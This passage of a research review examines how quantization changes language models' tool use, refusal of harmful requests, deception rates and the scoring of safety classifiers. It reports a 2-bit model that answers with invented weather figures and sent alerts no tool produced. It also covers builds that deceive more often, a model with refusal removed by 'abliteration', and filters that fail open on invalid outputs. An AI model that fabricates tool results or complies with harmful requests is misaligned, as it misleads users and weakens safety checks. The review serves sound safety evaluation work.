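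An operator therefore cannot use a GPTQ build of one model to predict which tasks a GPTQ build of another will lose first. Part of the disagreement may be noise, because the GPTQ comparison covers six pairs of models, and each model had only three or four GPTQ settings, compared with eight strengths for each pruning method. The comparison also covers only tasks, and the order of the formats, from choosing to writing twice, held in 19 of 21 combinations of model and compression method. At most 16 of those 19 used pruning, so at least three GPTQ combinations kept the order too.

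### Tool use at six precisions

An agent has to get both form and content right at every step, whether it calls a tool or gives a final answer, and a malformed call can spoil every step after it. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models on 67 agent tasks. The requests are mostly in Polish, and the models answer them using five simulated weather tools with English names. A typical task asks for the weather in one city, a forecast for a second city from a list that a tool returns, and an average temperature in Fahrenheit.

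Prejzner ran three models, Bielik-11B, Bielik-Minitron-7B and Llama-PLLuM-8B, in six llama.cpp formats each and measured the share of tasks passed. Bielik-Minitron-7B is a pruned and distilled version of Bielik-11B, and Llama-PLLuM-8B is a Polish adaptation of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Format | Bielik-11B | Bielik-Minitron-7B | Llama-PLLuM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 80.6% | 44.8% | 19.4% |
| Q6_K | 83.6% | 46.3% | 17.9% |
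| Q5_K_M | 74.6% | 52.2% | 10.4% |
| Q4_K_M | 53.7% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| Q3_K_M | 71.6% | 46.3% | 22.4% |
| Q2_K | 4.5% | 14.9% | 1.5% |

All three models' scores collapse between Q3_K_M and Q2_K. The 11B model passed 46 tasks at Q3_K_M that it failed at Q2_K, and only one showed the reverse. The counts were 21 and 0 for the 7B, and 14 and 0 for PLLuM. Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these differences. At Q3_K_M and above, scores do not fall steadily as precision drops. The 11B's seemingly large dip at Q4_K_M is no longer significant after Prejzner removes near-duplicate tasks and corrects for the number of comparisons.

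Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind PLLuM, averages about 4.0 bits per weight at Q3_K_M and about 3.2 at Q2_K, so the collapse begins near the highest bit widths that count as heavy quantization.

Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, found a similar drop in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, on English tasks about customer orders. The Q3_K_M build completed 16 tasks when every tool worked, while the Q2_K build completed fewer than eight. Prejzner attributes the threshold to llama.cpp's k-quants rather than to any one model, and Hu's result supports that. However, all of these models have between 7 and 11 billion parameters, and the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept most of its IFEval score at 2 bits even with plain rounding, so not every 2-bit model is useless.

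### How each model failed

At Q2_K, the 7B model failed slowly, with a median failure of four steps and 9,139 tokens. It used every allowed step in 19 of 57 failures, compared with 27 of 36 at Q3_K_M.

In 37 of its 64 failures at Q2_K, the 11B model gave a well-formed final answer at the first step without calling any tool. In 36 of these, it reported a temperature, a forecast or a sent alert that no tool had produced. A program that checked only the form would have accepted all 37 replies.

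Many of the invented answers draw on an example sentence in the system prompt, which reports 7.5°C and rain in Kraków. Eighteen of the 37 replies reuse the pattern of that sentence, and 15 of them keep the figure of 7.5°C. The system prompt still strongly influenced the replies, but the model copied the example instead of filling in the form with real data. This contradicts the hypothesis that rounding simply weakens the prompt's influence.

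PLLuM failed on content at every precision. Between 71.8% and 92.0% of its steps parsed, about as many as for the much stronger 11B, but it called the wrong tools or gave the wrong values. At 8 bits, excusing every failure that involved any format error would raise its score from 19.4% to 47.8% at most. When its score collapsed at Q2_K, PLLuM lost its few successes but showed no new kind of failure. It is a weak example of decline because it was poor at the task from the start and had failed an entry test that Prejzner set before the full run.

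These descriptions are based on steps, tokens and parsed replies. Prejzner also sorted the failures into categories, but many fit more than one, and the program assigns those to whichever category it checks first. Prejzner later found scoring errors that affect some of the arithmetic results but not the collapse.

### Repairing the form and forbidding the tools

If formatting errors caused the collapse, fixing them should recover many of the lost tasks. Prejzner ran every build a second time with a program that tried once to fix each malformed step. At 8 bits, this raised the 7B model's passes from 30 to 38. When a task needed a third tool, the model often wrote the tool's name in the field meant for the type of action, which the program could correct.

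At Q2_K, the repair added two passes for the 7B model, two for the 11B and none for PLLuM. A single repair attempt cannot fix every malformed step, so some of the remaining failures may still be formatting failures, though the 11B's instant answers contained nothing to repair.

Another of Prejzner's experiments is close to a direct test of whether a model follows a written prohibition. The prompt supplied all the temperatures the model needed and prohibited tool use. Prejzner ran ten versions of this task on both Bielik models at 8 and 4 bits. The 11B made no tool call in any of its 20 runs. The 7B violated the prohibition more often at 8 bits, where it called tools in all ten runs, than at 4 bits, where it made no valid call but attempted malformed ones in four runs.

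The 11B's replies at 4 bits show that a model can obey a prohibition and still fail the task. In nine of ten runs, it answered with error messages stating that it could not comply because it did not use tools. In three of these, it gave the correct value at the last step, but the earlier errors had already failed the task. At 8 bits it also obeyed the prohibition, but it usually averaged all four temperatures when the task asked for only two. Ten short tasks in two related models are a small sample, and Prejzner did not test the prohibition at 3 or 2 bits, where the hypothesis predicts that models would break it.

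### What a single cause would have to explain

If the hypothesis is correct, form should fail before content, and reading the output more leniently should recover the answer. The results from writing twice and function calling fit that prediction. Bielik-11B at Q2_K does the opposite, keeping the required form but inventing the content. In Hu's fault-free runs, Llama-3.1-8B at Q2_K also kept the form, writing strictly well-formed tool calls throughout 102 of 120 episodes, but it usually repeated the same call until it ran out of steps.

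The hypothesis is testable only if instruction-following means something narrow, such as keeping to a required form or obeying a stated prohibition. If repeating one call also counted as a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt asked the model to finish the task, then almost any failed task would count, including one that failed for lack of knowledge or reasoning. In the narrow sense, the loss of instruction-following explains only some of these collapses.

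Lower precision does not always make a model worse at giving answers in the required form. Hu also made a tool fail once in each task and tested whether the model recovered. The prompts asked for the final amount as a number, but under one of them the 8-bit Llama build gave an unevaluated expression such as 200.0 * 0.5 in 30 of its 38 successful recoveries. The 4-bit build did so in 3 of 20. Over all the tasks, the 8-bit build scored 28.3 points higher than the 4-bit build when the scoring program evaluated these expressions, but 15.0 points lower when the program rejected them.

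*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of coding agents on 115 problems, found a similar shift in failure types in Devstral-Small. The original model averaged 53.3 invalid returns, compared with 37.3 for a 4-bit AWQ build and 39.3 for a GPTQ build. Wrong answers rose from 44.7 to 51.0 and 51.7, respectively. The total number of failures barely changed, so quantization mostly replaced one kind of failure with others. Of eight comparisons between originals and 4-bit builds, only these two showed a significant change in the mix of failures.

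At 4 bits, the original model's weaknesses may be a better guide to what will fail. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared an agent with its 4-bit AWQ build on simulated telecom support. Under the benchmark's limit of ten failed tool calls per episode, the quantized build scored only 1.3 points below the original. When the limit was two, the gap grew to 16.7 points. The additional failures were of kinds that already occurred in the original, and models that had few of them at full precision lost little from quantization.

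IFEval scores in *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. DeepSeek-V2-Lite fully followed 43.1% of the prompts before compression and 35.5% after 4-bit AWQ quantization. Qwen2.5-32B barely changed, going from 80.0% to 80.6%. Two models are too few to establish a rule, especially since these two differ in many ways besides their starting scores.

Amplification does not apply straightforwardly to heavy quantization. Bielik-11B's median failure lasted six steps at 8 bits but one step at Q2_K, because the model had begun to answer without looking anything up.

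## Tests of refusal in quantized models

If weaker instruction-following made quantized models unsafe, the builds worst at following harmless instructions should also comply with harmful requests most often. Few studies measure both in the same builds. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) does so for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, comparing the original with an 8-bit build and two 4-bit builds. One 4-bit build used AWQ, and the other, which the paper calls INT4, used plain rounding in groups of 128 weights.

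The evaluation used 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks. InFoBench contains explicit, harmless instructions, and WildChat-nontoxic contains ordinary requests from real users, many of them vague. SORRY-Bench contains requests that a model should refuse. DeceptionBench contains requests to deceive, sometimes in morally grey situations. Each prompt was preceded by five worked examples because the model wrote more coherently with them. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the replies.

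| Build | InFoBench: instructions followed | WildChat: requests fulfilled | SORRY-Bench: harmful requests fulfilled | DeceptionBench: deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 66.0% | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| 8-bit | 80.3% | 62.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 77.7% | 62.3% | 11.0% | 45.3% |
| INT4 | 82.3% | 57.7% | 19.0% | 53.7% |

The INT4 build lost only 1.0 point of instruction-following on InFoBench, but its rate of fulfilling harmful requests rose by 4.3 points and its rate of deceptive replies rose by 11.0 points. The AWQ build lost 5.7 points on InFoBench, yet its rate of fulfilling harmful requests fell by 3.7 points. Across the three builds, those that lost more instruction-following fulfilled fewer harmful requests, the opposite of what we would expect if that loss caused the safety failures.

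On WildChat, by contrast, the INT4 build had the largest loss, at 8.3 points. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization makes it harder for the model to interpret vague requests. But answering a vague request well also takes knowledge, and the INT4 build lost 4.4 points on MMLU. InFoBench is closer to a test of instruction-following in the narrow sense.

Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. Agnihotri and colleagues ran each test once and report no confidence intervals. The 4.3-point rise in harmful fulfilment reflects 57 fulfilled prompts instead of 44, and its 95% interval is about ±6 points if the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples. The AWQ build's loss on InFoBench has a similar interval. Even the 8-bit build, whose weights barely differ from the original's, had a deception rate 4.3 points higher. The clearest result is the INT4 build's 11.0-point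 rise in deception, with an interval of about ±8 points, but it is also the largest difference among twelve comparisons.

The INT4 build also fulfilled more harmful requests than the original when the replies were labelled in other ways. On 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, the benchmark's own judge gave fulfilment rates of 44.1% for the INT4 build and 35.9% for the original. A list of refusal phrases gave 46.2% and 38.3%. These rates are more than twice those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels, so the absolute figures mean little, but the INT4 build was more compliant under every method. It probably did refuse somewhat less while following explicit instructions about as well as before. That looks more like damage to refusal than a loss of instruction-following, since a model that deceives when asked to is following its prompt.

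### When repetition counts as compliance

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B failed differently. The judge found that the original model fulfilled 56.7% of 450 SORRY-Bench prompts and the INT4 build 77.6%. The INT4 build's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. This suggests that it could no longer write properly, so the rise in fulfilled prompts is not clear evidence of a loss of refusal.

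Agnihotri and colleagues checked for this by counting repeated 3-grams, which are runs of three consecutive words or tokens. For each reply they computed

R = (N_total − N_unique) / N_total

where N_total is the number of 3-grams in the reply and N_unique is the number of different ones. They marked a reply as incoherent if R exceeded 30%. For example, a reply that consists of "I cannot do that" written three times has 12 words and therefore ten 3-grams, of which four are different, so R is 60%.

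This example also shows a limit of the check, because the reply is repetitive but plainly a refusal. Gibberish with no repetition would get an R of zero and pass as coherent. Still, the check marked 3.1% of the original's replies as incoherent, 7.6% of the AWQ build's and 42% of the INT4 build's, a difference far too large to dismiss.

When one prompt asked for the meanest possible insult, the INT4 build replied that it was not insinuating anything, then kept returning to the word "insinuating". A judge that decides whether a reply fulfils the request has no suitable label for this. It may score the reply as compliance because the reply stays near the topic and never clearly declines. Matching replies against a list of refusal phrases is even more prone to this error, because any reply without a listed phrase counts as compliant.

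The published totals show that this happened often. The judge marked 349 of the INT4 build's 450 replies as fulfilling the request, but only 261 replies passed the repetition check, so the judge must have counted at least 88 repetitive replies as fulfilment. The build had only 94 more replies marked as fulfilment than the original did. If the judge counted all 189 repetitive replies, the build fulfilled 61% of the requests that it answered coherently, not far above the original's overall rate of 57%.

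Some of the repetitive replies may have given harmful content before they began to loop, so the real increase could be larger. But the 20.9-point rise is poor evidence of lost refusal, and it isn't evidence of lost instruction-following either, because the build could hardly produce coherent text.

### Refusal losses in builds that still write well

General incoherence cannot explain a loss of refusal in a build that still writes well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) searched for such builds among 51 model-format pairs, covering six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Six of the pairs are high-precision baselines, one for each model, and the other 45 are more heavily compressed builds in llama.cpp formats, AWQ or GPTQ.

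Kadadekar classed a build as a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while the quality of its ordinary text improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline. A build was "near-hidden" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points and its quality stayed within 5 points of the baseline. Nine builds met the first definition, and Mistral-7B at Q2_K met only the second. The quality figures below are BERTScores, which measure how closely a reply matches a reference answer in meaning.

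| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
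| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The table shows seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. It leaves out those of Qwen2.5-1.5B because they lost quality and refusal together, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. As precision fell, quality (measured by BERTScore) and refusal moved together in three of the six models and in opposite directions in the other three. If general damage caused the loss of refusal, both should have fallen together in all six, although each correlation is based on only a handful of builds.

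The refusal figures come from matching replies against a list of about 15 phrase patterns, which overstates the losses. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a self-published account of the same 51 pairs, gives both the phrase-list results and those of a judge model, Gemma 3 12B. For the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, refusal fell from 93.6% to 25.5% by the phrase list and from 100% to 55.7% by the judge. For the GPTQ build of Phi-2, the phrase list counted 3.2% of replies as refusals, and the judge counted 41.9%.

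Changes in wording probably account for much of this. Kadadekar found that the builds with the largest losses also opened their refusals in more varied ways, and a fixed list of phrases will miss refusals with unfamiliar openings. For Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, where the model had no large loss, the phrase list and the judge differed by 65 points. A 12-point change measured with such a list could come entirely from rewording.

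Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the replies as a check. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds changed category. The largest losses are therefore unlikely to result from the quirks of one judge. The smaller losses are less certain. Under the first judge, no Q3_K_S build changed its refusal rate by more than 8.2 points, so Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S would miss the 10-point threshold. Banterhearts puts the smallest change that the tests could reliably detect at 18.3 points, and five of the ten builds changed by less than that.

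The quality scores raise another doubt. After rounding to 4 bits, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B gained 8.5 points on BERTScore and 27.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It would be odd for this rounding to improve a model's text. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the build writing fuller text because it complies with harmful requests, but the quality tests consisted of summaries, questions, code and other harmless tasks, where such compliance can't help.

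A difference in software is a more plausible cause. Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, ran the llama.cpp builds, while two other libraries ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds. If the programs applied the chat template differently, for instance, text quality and the refusal rate could both change even if rounding had no effect. Kadadekar kept the decoding settings fixed, but that would not remove such a difference. The experiment shows that these builds refused much less when run this way, but it is less certain how much of the loss comes from quantization.

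Kaya's results are another reason for caution. In that study, neither the AWQ nor the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with significantly more jailbreaks than the original model, but in Kadadekar's builds of the same model, refusal fell by 21 to 23 points.

### Little change in most models at 4 bits

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from Kadadekar's. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies.

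At 4 bits, attack success (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful reply) stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest safeguards of the nine; its attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary quantization is usually neutral for safety. They used AWQ at 4 bits, as Kadadekar did, so neither the method nor the bit width alone can explain Kadadekar's large losses.

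Prasad and Pal found that temperature mattered more than quantization. At the highest temperature, their measure of how often a model's decisions changed reached 53.0%, even where average attack success changed only modestly. If a study samples one reply per prompt at a high temperature, many of the differences it records between a quantized model and its original could therefore be unrelated to rounding. They found no general tendency for quantization and temperature to worsen each other's effects.

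Small models seem to be more vulnerable. In Kadadekar's study, GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B by 68 points and that of Llama-3.2-3B by 21, as measured by the phrase list. *MOMAT* reports that rounding the weights to 4 bits and the activations to 8 raised attack success in a 7B model by 4.4 points on one set of harmful requests and 3.0 on another. In a 13B model, attack success fell by 0.7 and 2.0 points. These are only a few models, and changes of 2 to 4 points are within the range of noise in most of these tests. SmolLM3-3B's weak starting point may matter as much as its size.

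### Refusal at 2 and 3 bits

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tests models quantized to as few as 2 bits, whereas most audits stop at 4. The study now covers 66 quantized variants and, according to Kaya's summary, finds that no method is consistently the safest. An earlier version gives detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1,067 questions chosen because a well-trained model would probably decline them. Gemma 2 27B classified each reply as safe or unsafe.

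QUIK rounds most weights to 4 bits but keeps the most sensitive ones at higher precision. QUIP# and AQLM are vector methods.

| Method | Bits | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QUIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so an operator who picked a method from the results on one of these models could have made the worst choice for the other. The number of bits does not reliably predict safety either. The 2-bit AQLM build of Llama gave safe replies more often than the 4-bit QUIP# build, and QUIP# did equally badly on Llama at 4 bits and at 2.

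Kharinaev and colleagues also had five linguists label the replies of the original Llama and some of its builds. The linguists could choose "error" for gibberish or repeated text, so they did not have to label an incoherent reply safe or unsafe. The original gave 90.6% safe replies, 7.4% unsafe ones and 0.7% errors. The 2-bit QUIP# build gave 78.8% safe replies, 13.5% unsafe ones and 6.3% errors.

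The share of safe replies fell by 11.8 points, of which additional unsafe replies made up only 6.1 and errors nearly all the rest. With only two labels, the linguists could have counted the errors as unsafe, making the loss of safety look almost twice as large, or hidden them among the safe replies. With 1,067 questions, a 6.1-point rise in unsafe replies is too large to be noise, so this is good evidence that a 2-bit model can become more harmful while most of its replies remain coherent.

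The same linguists labelled 37.0% of replies unsafe from an "abliterated" Llama, from which researchers had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. The 2-bit build's share of unsafe replies rose above the original model's by about a fifth as much as the abliterated model's did, so heavy quantization damaged refusal but did not come close to removing it.

Kharinaev and colleagues did not measure instruction-following, so their results can't show whether its loss caused the unsafe replies. The other evidence at this precision comes from Q2_K, the format at which tool use collapsed in Prejzner's and Hu's experiments. Refusal rates in Kadadekar's Q2_K builds of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B fell by 11 to 12 points when scored with the phrase list. When scored by the judge, the largest change in any of the six models at Q2_K was 16.4 points. Banterhearts reports that the phrase-list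 refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 57 points at the same precision.

Bielik-11B, by comparison, lost almost all of its ability to complete tool tasks at Q2_K. The models differ, and an agent task can go wrong in many more ways than a refusal. Still, if both abilities depended on the same capacity to follow instructions, it would be surprising for one to nearly disappear while the other mostly survived. Refusal may be easier to preserve because training reinforces it strongly and a familiar opening is often enough to complete it.

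### Accuracy and refusal in medical models

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested whether quantized models that keep their medical knowledge also keep refusing unethical requests. They compared 16-bit versions of five models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with versions quantized to 8 and 4 bits using GPTQ. They measured refusal with 450 requests for help with acts that breach medical ethics, and used a keyword classifier to sort the replies into refusals and unsafe compliance.

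At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, fell only slightly, from 59.6% to 58.9%. Its refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. Twagirayezu and Mitra describe this as a 17.8% loss relative to the original rate, which is 6.6 points, or about 30 of the 450 requests. The 95% interval is roughly ±6 points, so the loss is probably real but could be quite small.

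Lost knowledge is not a good explanation for safety failures in a model that still answers exam questions as well as before, but lost instruction-following is harder to exclude. On HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria to score long answers to patients and clinicians, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 0.236 to 0.229. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite result, losing 23% of its score at 4 bits while its measured refusal rate rose slightly.

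These results suggest, though both are uncertain, that quantization can damage refusal and conversational performance separately, since one model lost refusal while keeping its conversational performance and the other did the reverse. Each model graded its own HealthBench answers, so quantization may have changed the grading as well as the answers. Twagirayezu and Mitra also warn that Llama's gain in refusal may be an artifact of the keyword classifier.

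The refusal classifier would count a malformed reply as unsafe compliance if it contained no refusal phrase. Twagirayezu and Mitra excluded Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B from HealthBench because the models don't follow instructions and produced malformed replies, but kept both in the refusal test. The unquantized versions refused 10.2% and 30.9% of the requests there, while the three instruction-tuned models refused between 37% and 75%. Meditron and BioMistral may well be more willing to help with unethical requests, but malformed replies could also have lowered their refusal rates. At 4 bits, Meditron's refusal rate fell by a further 28% in relative terms, or about 13 requests.

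### How a less obedient model can be less harmful

To give a harmful answer, a model must fail to refuse and must also manage to do what the user asked. If r is the share of harmful requests that it refuses and f is the share of the remaining requests that it actually carries out, then

harmful replies = (1 − r) × f

Suppose the original model refuses 80% of harmful requests and carries out 90% of the rest. It then gives harmful answers to 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% of harmful requests. A quantized build refuses only 70%, but it follows instructions so much less reliably that it carries out only half of the rest, and so gives harmful answers to 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%. Using the same replies, a study that counted refusals would report that safety fell by 10 percentage points, while a study that counted harmful answers would report that it rose by 3.

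This may explain part of the disagreement between the audits. Kadadekar counted refusals and found fewer after quantization, as did Twagirayezu and Mitra, whereas Prasad and Pal counted successful attacks and usually found no change or an improvement. A build that loses both refusal and competence would tend to produce this pattern, although none of these studies reports r and f separately for the same replies.

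A model so badly broken that it writes only gibberish is harmless. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* scores models by the share of harmful replies they give to 939 requests that they should refuse. The broken model should score close to zero, which is the best possible result.

Milder losses of instruction-following could have the same effect, especially with jailbreaks that work only if the model follows the role-play or long set of rules wrapped around a harmful request. Kharinaev and colleagues cite an earlier study by Belkhiter and colleagues in which quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better. The AWQ build of Qwen3-4B also fits this explanation, since it followed fewer harmless instructions and fulfilled fewer harmful requests, but both changes were within the noise.

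A quantized model may also give fewer harmful replies because it refuses more often. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also declined more harmless requests written in the same style, which suggests that it had become more cautious and not merely less able. To distinguish caution from lost ability, a study has to record refusals, completed requests and incoherent replies separately, and include harmless requests of the same form and difficulty.

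The choice of measure can't explain every disagreement. Kadadekar and Kaya built copies of the same model with the same methods but got different results. Kharinaev and colleagues compared three 4-bit methods on two models and found that QUIK was the best for one and the worst for the other. Each build has its own pattern of rounding errors, and the prompts, software and judge also differ. Bit width alone is an equally poor guide when an operator rounds only the KV cache. Xu and colleagues found that the precision at which refusals collapsed differed by up to four bits between model families.

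These benchmarks also mainly test refusals that a model learned in training, so they do not show whether an operator's written prohibitions fail first, which is the hypothesis's most specific prediction. Testing it would require giving the same quantized model some requests that it was trained to refuse and others that only the operator prohibits, then comparing how often it complies with each. None of these audits made that comparison. The closest experiment, Prejzner's test of a ban on tool use, did not go below 4 bits.

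## Classification tasks, safety filters and multiple-choice tests

Refusal tests need a judge to interpret free text, whereas each item in a classification task has a right label that the model only has to give. The score can still depend on how researchers read that label. They do this in two different ways, and the same quantized build can score well under one and very badly under the other.

### Parsing and option scoring

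With parsing, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for a permitted label. If there is none, the output is invalid. With option scoring, which Wang and Bagci used for their choosing format, the model writes nothing and the researchers take the permitted label to which the model gives the highest probability.

Suppose a quantized moderation model gives "safe" a probability of 2%, "unsafe" 1%, and "Respectful", the first word of a lecture, 60%. Option scoring compares only the two labels and returns "safe", while a parser reading the model's generated text gets the lecture. Option scoring can't produce an invalid output because it always picks a label, however unlikely the model was to write one.

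Option probabilities are more meaningful when the model's most probable next token is usually one of the options. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, used option scoring on three language models that judged which of two answers was better, "A" or "B". On 200 prompts, the most probable next token was one of those letters 100%, 98% and 100% of the time, so these models would nearly always have written a valid verdict without option scoring.

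Errors can also come from the program that parses a model's output. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program checked for "CORRECT" before checking for "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", it read every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT" and gave a 1.5B model a perfect score on trivia questions. A safety filter that checked for "safe" before "unsafe" would likewise let through everything the model labeled "unsafe".

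Invalid outputs can also come from the software that runs the model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that about 24% of one judge's written verdicts failed to parse, compared with almost none of another's, and attributes this to a generation bug. When the software forced every reply into a fixed structure, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid. Forcing the structure is useful in practice, but it hides format failures, much as option scoring does. The label in a valid verdict can also still be wrong.

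### A worked example

In an invented example, an original model labels 180 of 200 messages correctly, or 90%. Its 2-bit version gives 120 valid labels, of which 100 are right. The other 80 outputs are invalid, though 60 of them contain the right label in a form that the program can't read.

Strict scoring counts only the 100 correct labels given in a valid format, so accuracy falls 40 points, from 90% to 50%. Counting the 60 correct labels in invalid formats as well gives 160 correct labels, or 80%. Format failures therefore account for 30 points of the loss and content failures for 10. This assumes that none of the 60 replies hedges, as in "this could be safe or unsafe".

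Some studies exclude invalid outputs instead. The build then gets 100 of 120 labels right, or 83%, and its loss of content appears to be 7 points. This understates the loss because the build was right less often in its invalid replies (60 of 80) than in its valid ones.

The harm to a forum depends on what its program does with an invalid output. Suppose half of the 200 messages are harmful, and every kind of result, including the original model's errors, splits evenly between harmful and harmless messages.

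| Model and rule | Harmful messages let through, of 100 | Harmless messages blocked, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 |
| Build, invalid counts as "safe" | 50 | 10 |
| Build, invalid counts as "unsafe" | 10 | 50 |

Under the first rule, the filter fails open, letting through five times as many harmful messages as before, and nobody sees an error. Under the second, it blocks half of all harmless messages. Both rules give 70% accuracy, so the operator could not tell from accuracy alone which problem the forum has. The OWASP benchmark's rule fails open because it counts every reply without the word "unsafe" as safe.

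### Invalid answers from Llama-3.1-8B

*Attestable Audits* reports a real case. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in capitals, to answer MMLU questions with A, B, C or D and no other text. A 4-bit build scored 51.4% when unparsable replies counted as wrong and 57.4% when the researchers excluded them, so about one reply in ten was unparsable. The paper also gives two scores for the 16-bit model, 54.6% and 58.9%. If these are the same two measures, about 7% of the 16-bit model's replies were also unparsable, and most of the 4-bit build's format failures can't be blamed on quantization.

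In a separate comparison, the 4-bit and 8-bit builds gave valid replies at almost the same rate, and only the 2-bit build gave more invalid ones. The paper does not report how many of the invalid replies contained the right letter, so the 2-bit build's lost accuracy can't be separated into formatting errors and wrong answers, as it was in the example.

In the same comparison's toxicity test, the 2-bit build gave toxic replies to 10 of 500 prompts, the 4-bit build to 12 and the 8-bit build to 11. The 2-bit build broke the answer format more often but was no more toxic. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because fewer than 2% of the prompts were jailbreak attempts.

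### The SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports that 99.8% of replies from Gemma-7B-Instruct under SmoothQuant were "invalid", meaning that they were not natural sentences or had nothing to do with the request. A Gemini model assigned the labels, marking replies to 315 harmful requests as safe, unsafe or invalid. The requests set no answer format, so the 99.8% figure does not measure failure to follow formatting instructions.

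Other tests of the same build show what went wrong.

| Test | How researchers read the answer | Original | SmoothQuant build |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench, accuracy | Option scoring | 66.6% | 35.8% |
| MBBQ in English, accuracy | Parsing | 58.6% | 1.5% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | A judge compares free replies | 60.2% | 0.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs in English, likelihood gap | Sentence probabilities | 9.0 | 65.5 |

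SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. The model wrote nothing in this test, so failure to follow an answer format could not lower its score, yet the build's score fell close to that of guessing among three options. CrowS-Pairs measures the gap between the log-likelihoods of two similar sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. A sevenfold increase in that gap means the build no longer gives sensible probabilities to ordinary English, which is damage to the model itself rather than a loss of instruction-following.

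The paper attributes Gemma's result with SmoothQuant to activation spikes, which are occasional huge numbers passed between the model's layers. SmoothQuant rounds these numbers to 8 bits, and a spike makes the rounding coarser, just as one large weight does. SmoothQuant changed the SafetyBench scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by less than a point. The paper calls SmoothQuant and Gemma incompatible and excludes the pair from its later analysis.

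Two further tests gave the broken build an attack success rate of 100%, when it should have been near zero. The classifier used in one test could answer only yes or no. The Gemini judge, which could also choose "invalid", found no unsafe replies.

A milder form of this problem affects the paper's conclusion that quantization harms safety most outside English. On the harmful requests in Korean, GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's safe replies from 15.2% to 6.9%, but unsafe replies also fell, from 26.3% to 20.5%, while invalid replies rose from 58.1% to 72.2%. The quantized model mainly became worse at answering in Korean, which the original model already did badly. Gemma's 7.0-point drop in safe Korean replies under GPTQ is better evidence of a loss of safety, because its unsafe replies rose by 5.7 points.

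### Option scoring compared with generation

Qwen3-1.7B seems to tolerate 4-bit rounding fairly well, judging by its option-scored results. Agnihotri and colleagues used both test methods on its INT4 build, the one that often fell into loops.

| Test | Subject | Reading | Original | INT4 build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | Option scoring | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | Option scoring | 50.4% | 47.8% |
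| ETHICS | Moral judgement | Option scoring | 64.4% | 60.1% |
| GPQA | Expert science | Option scoring | 31.0% | 25.9% |
| MGSM, English | School mathematics | Generation | 13.2% | 5.6% |
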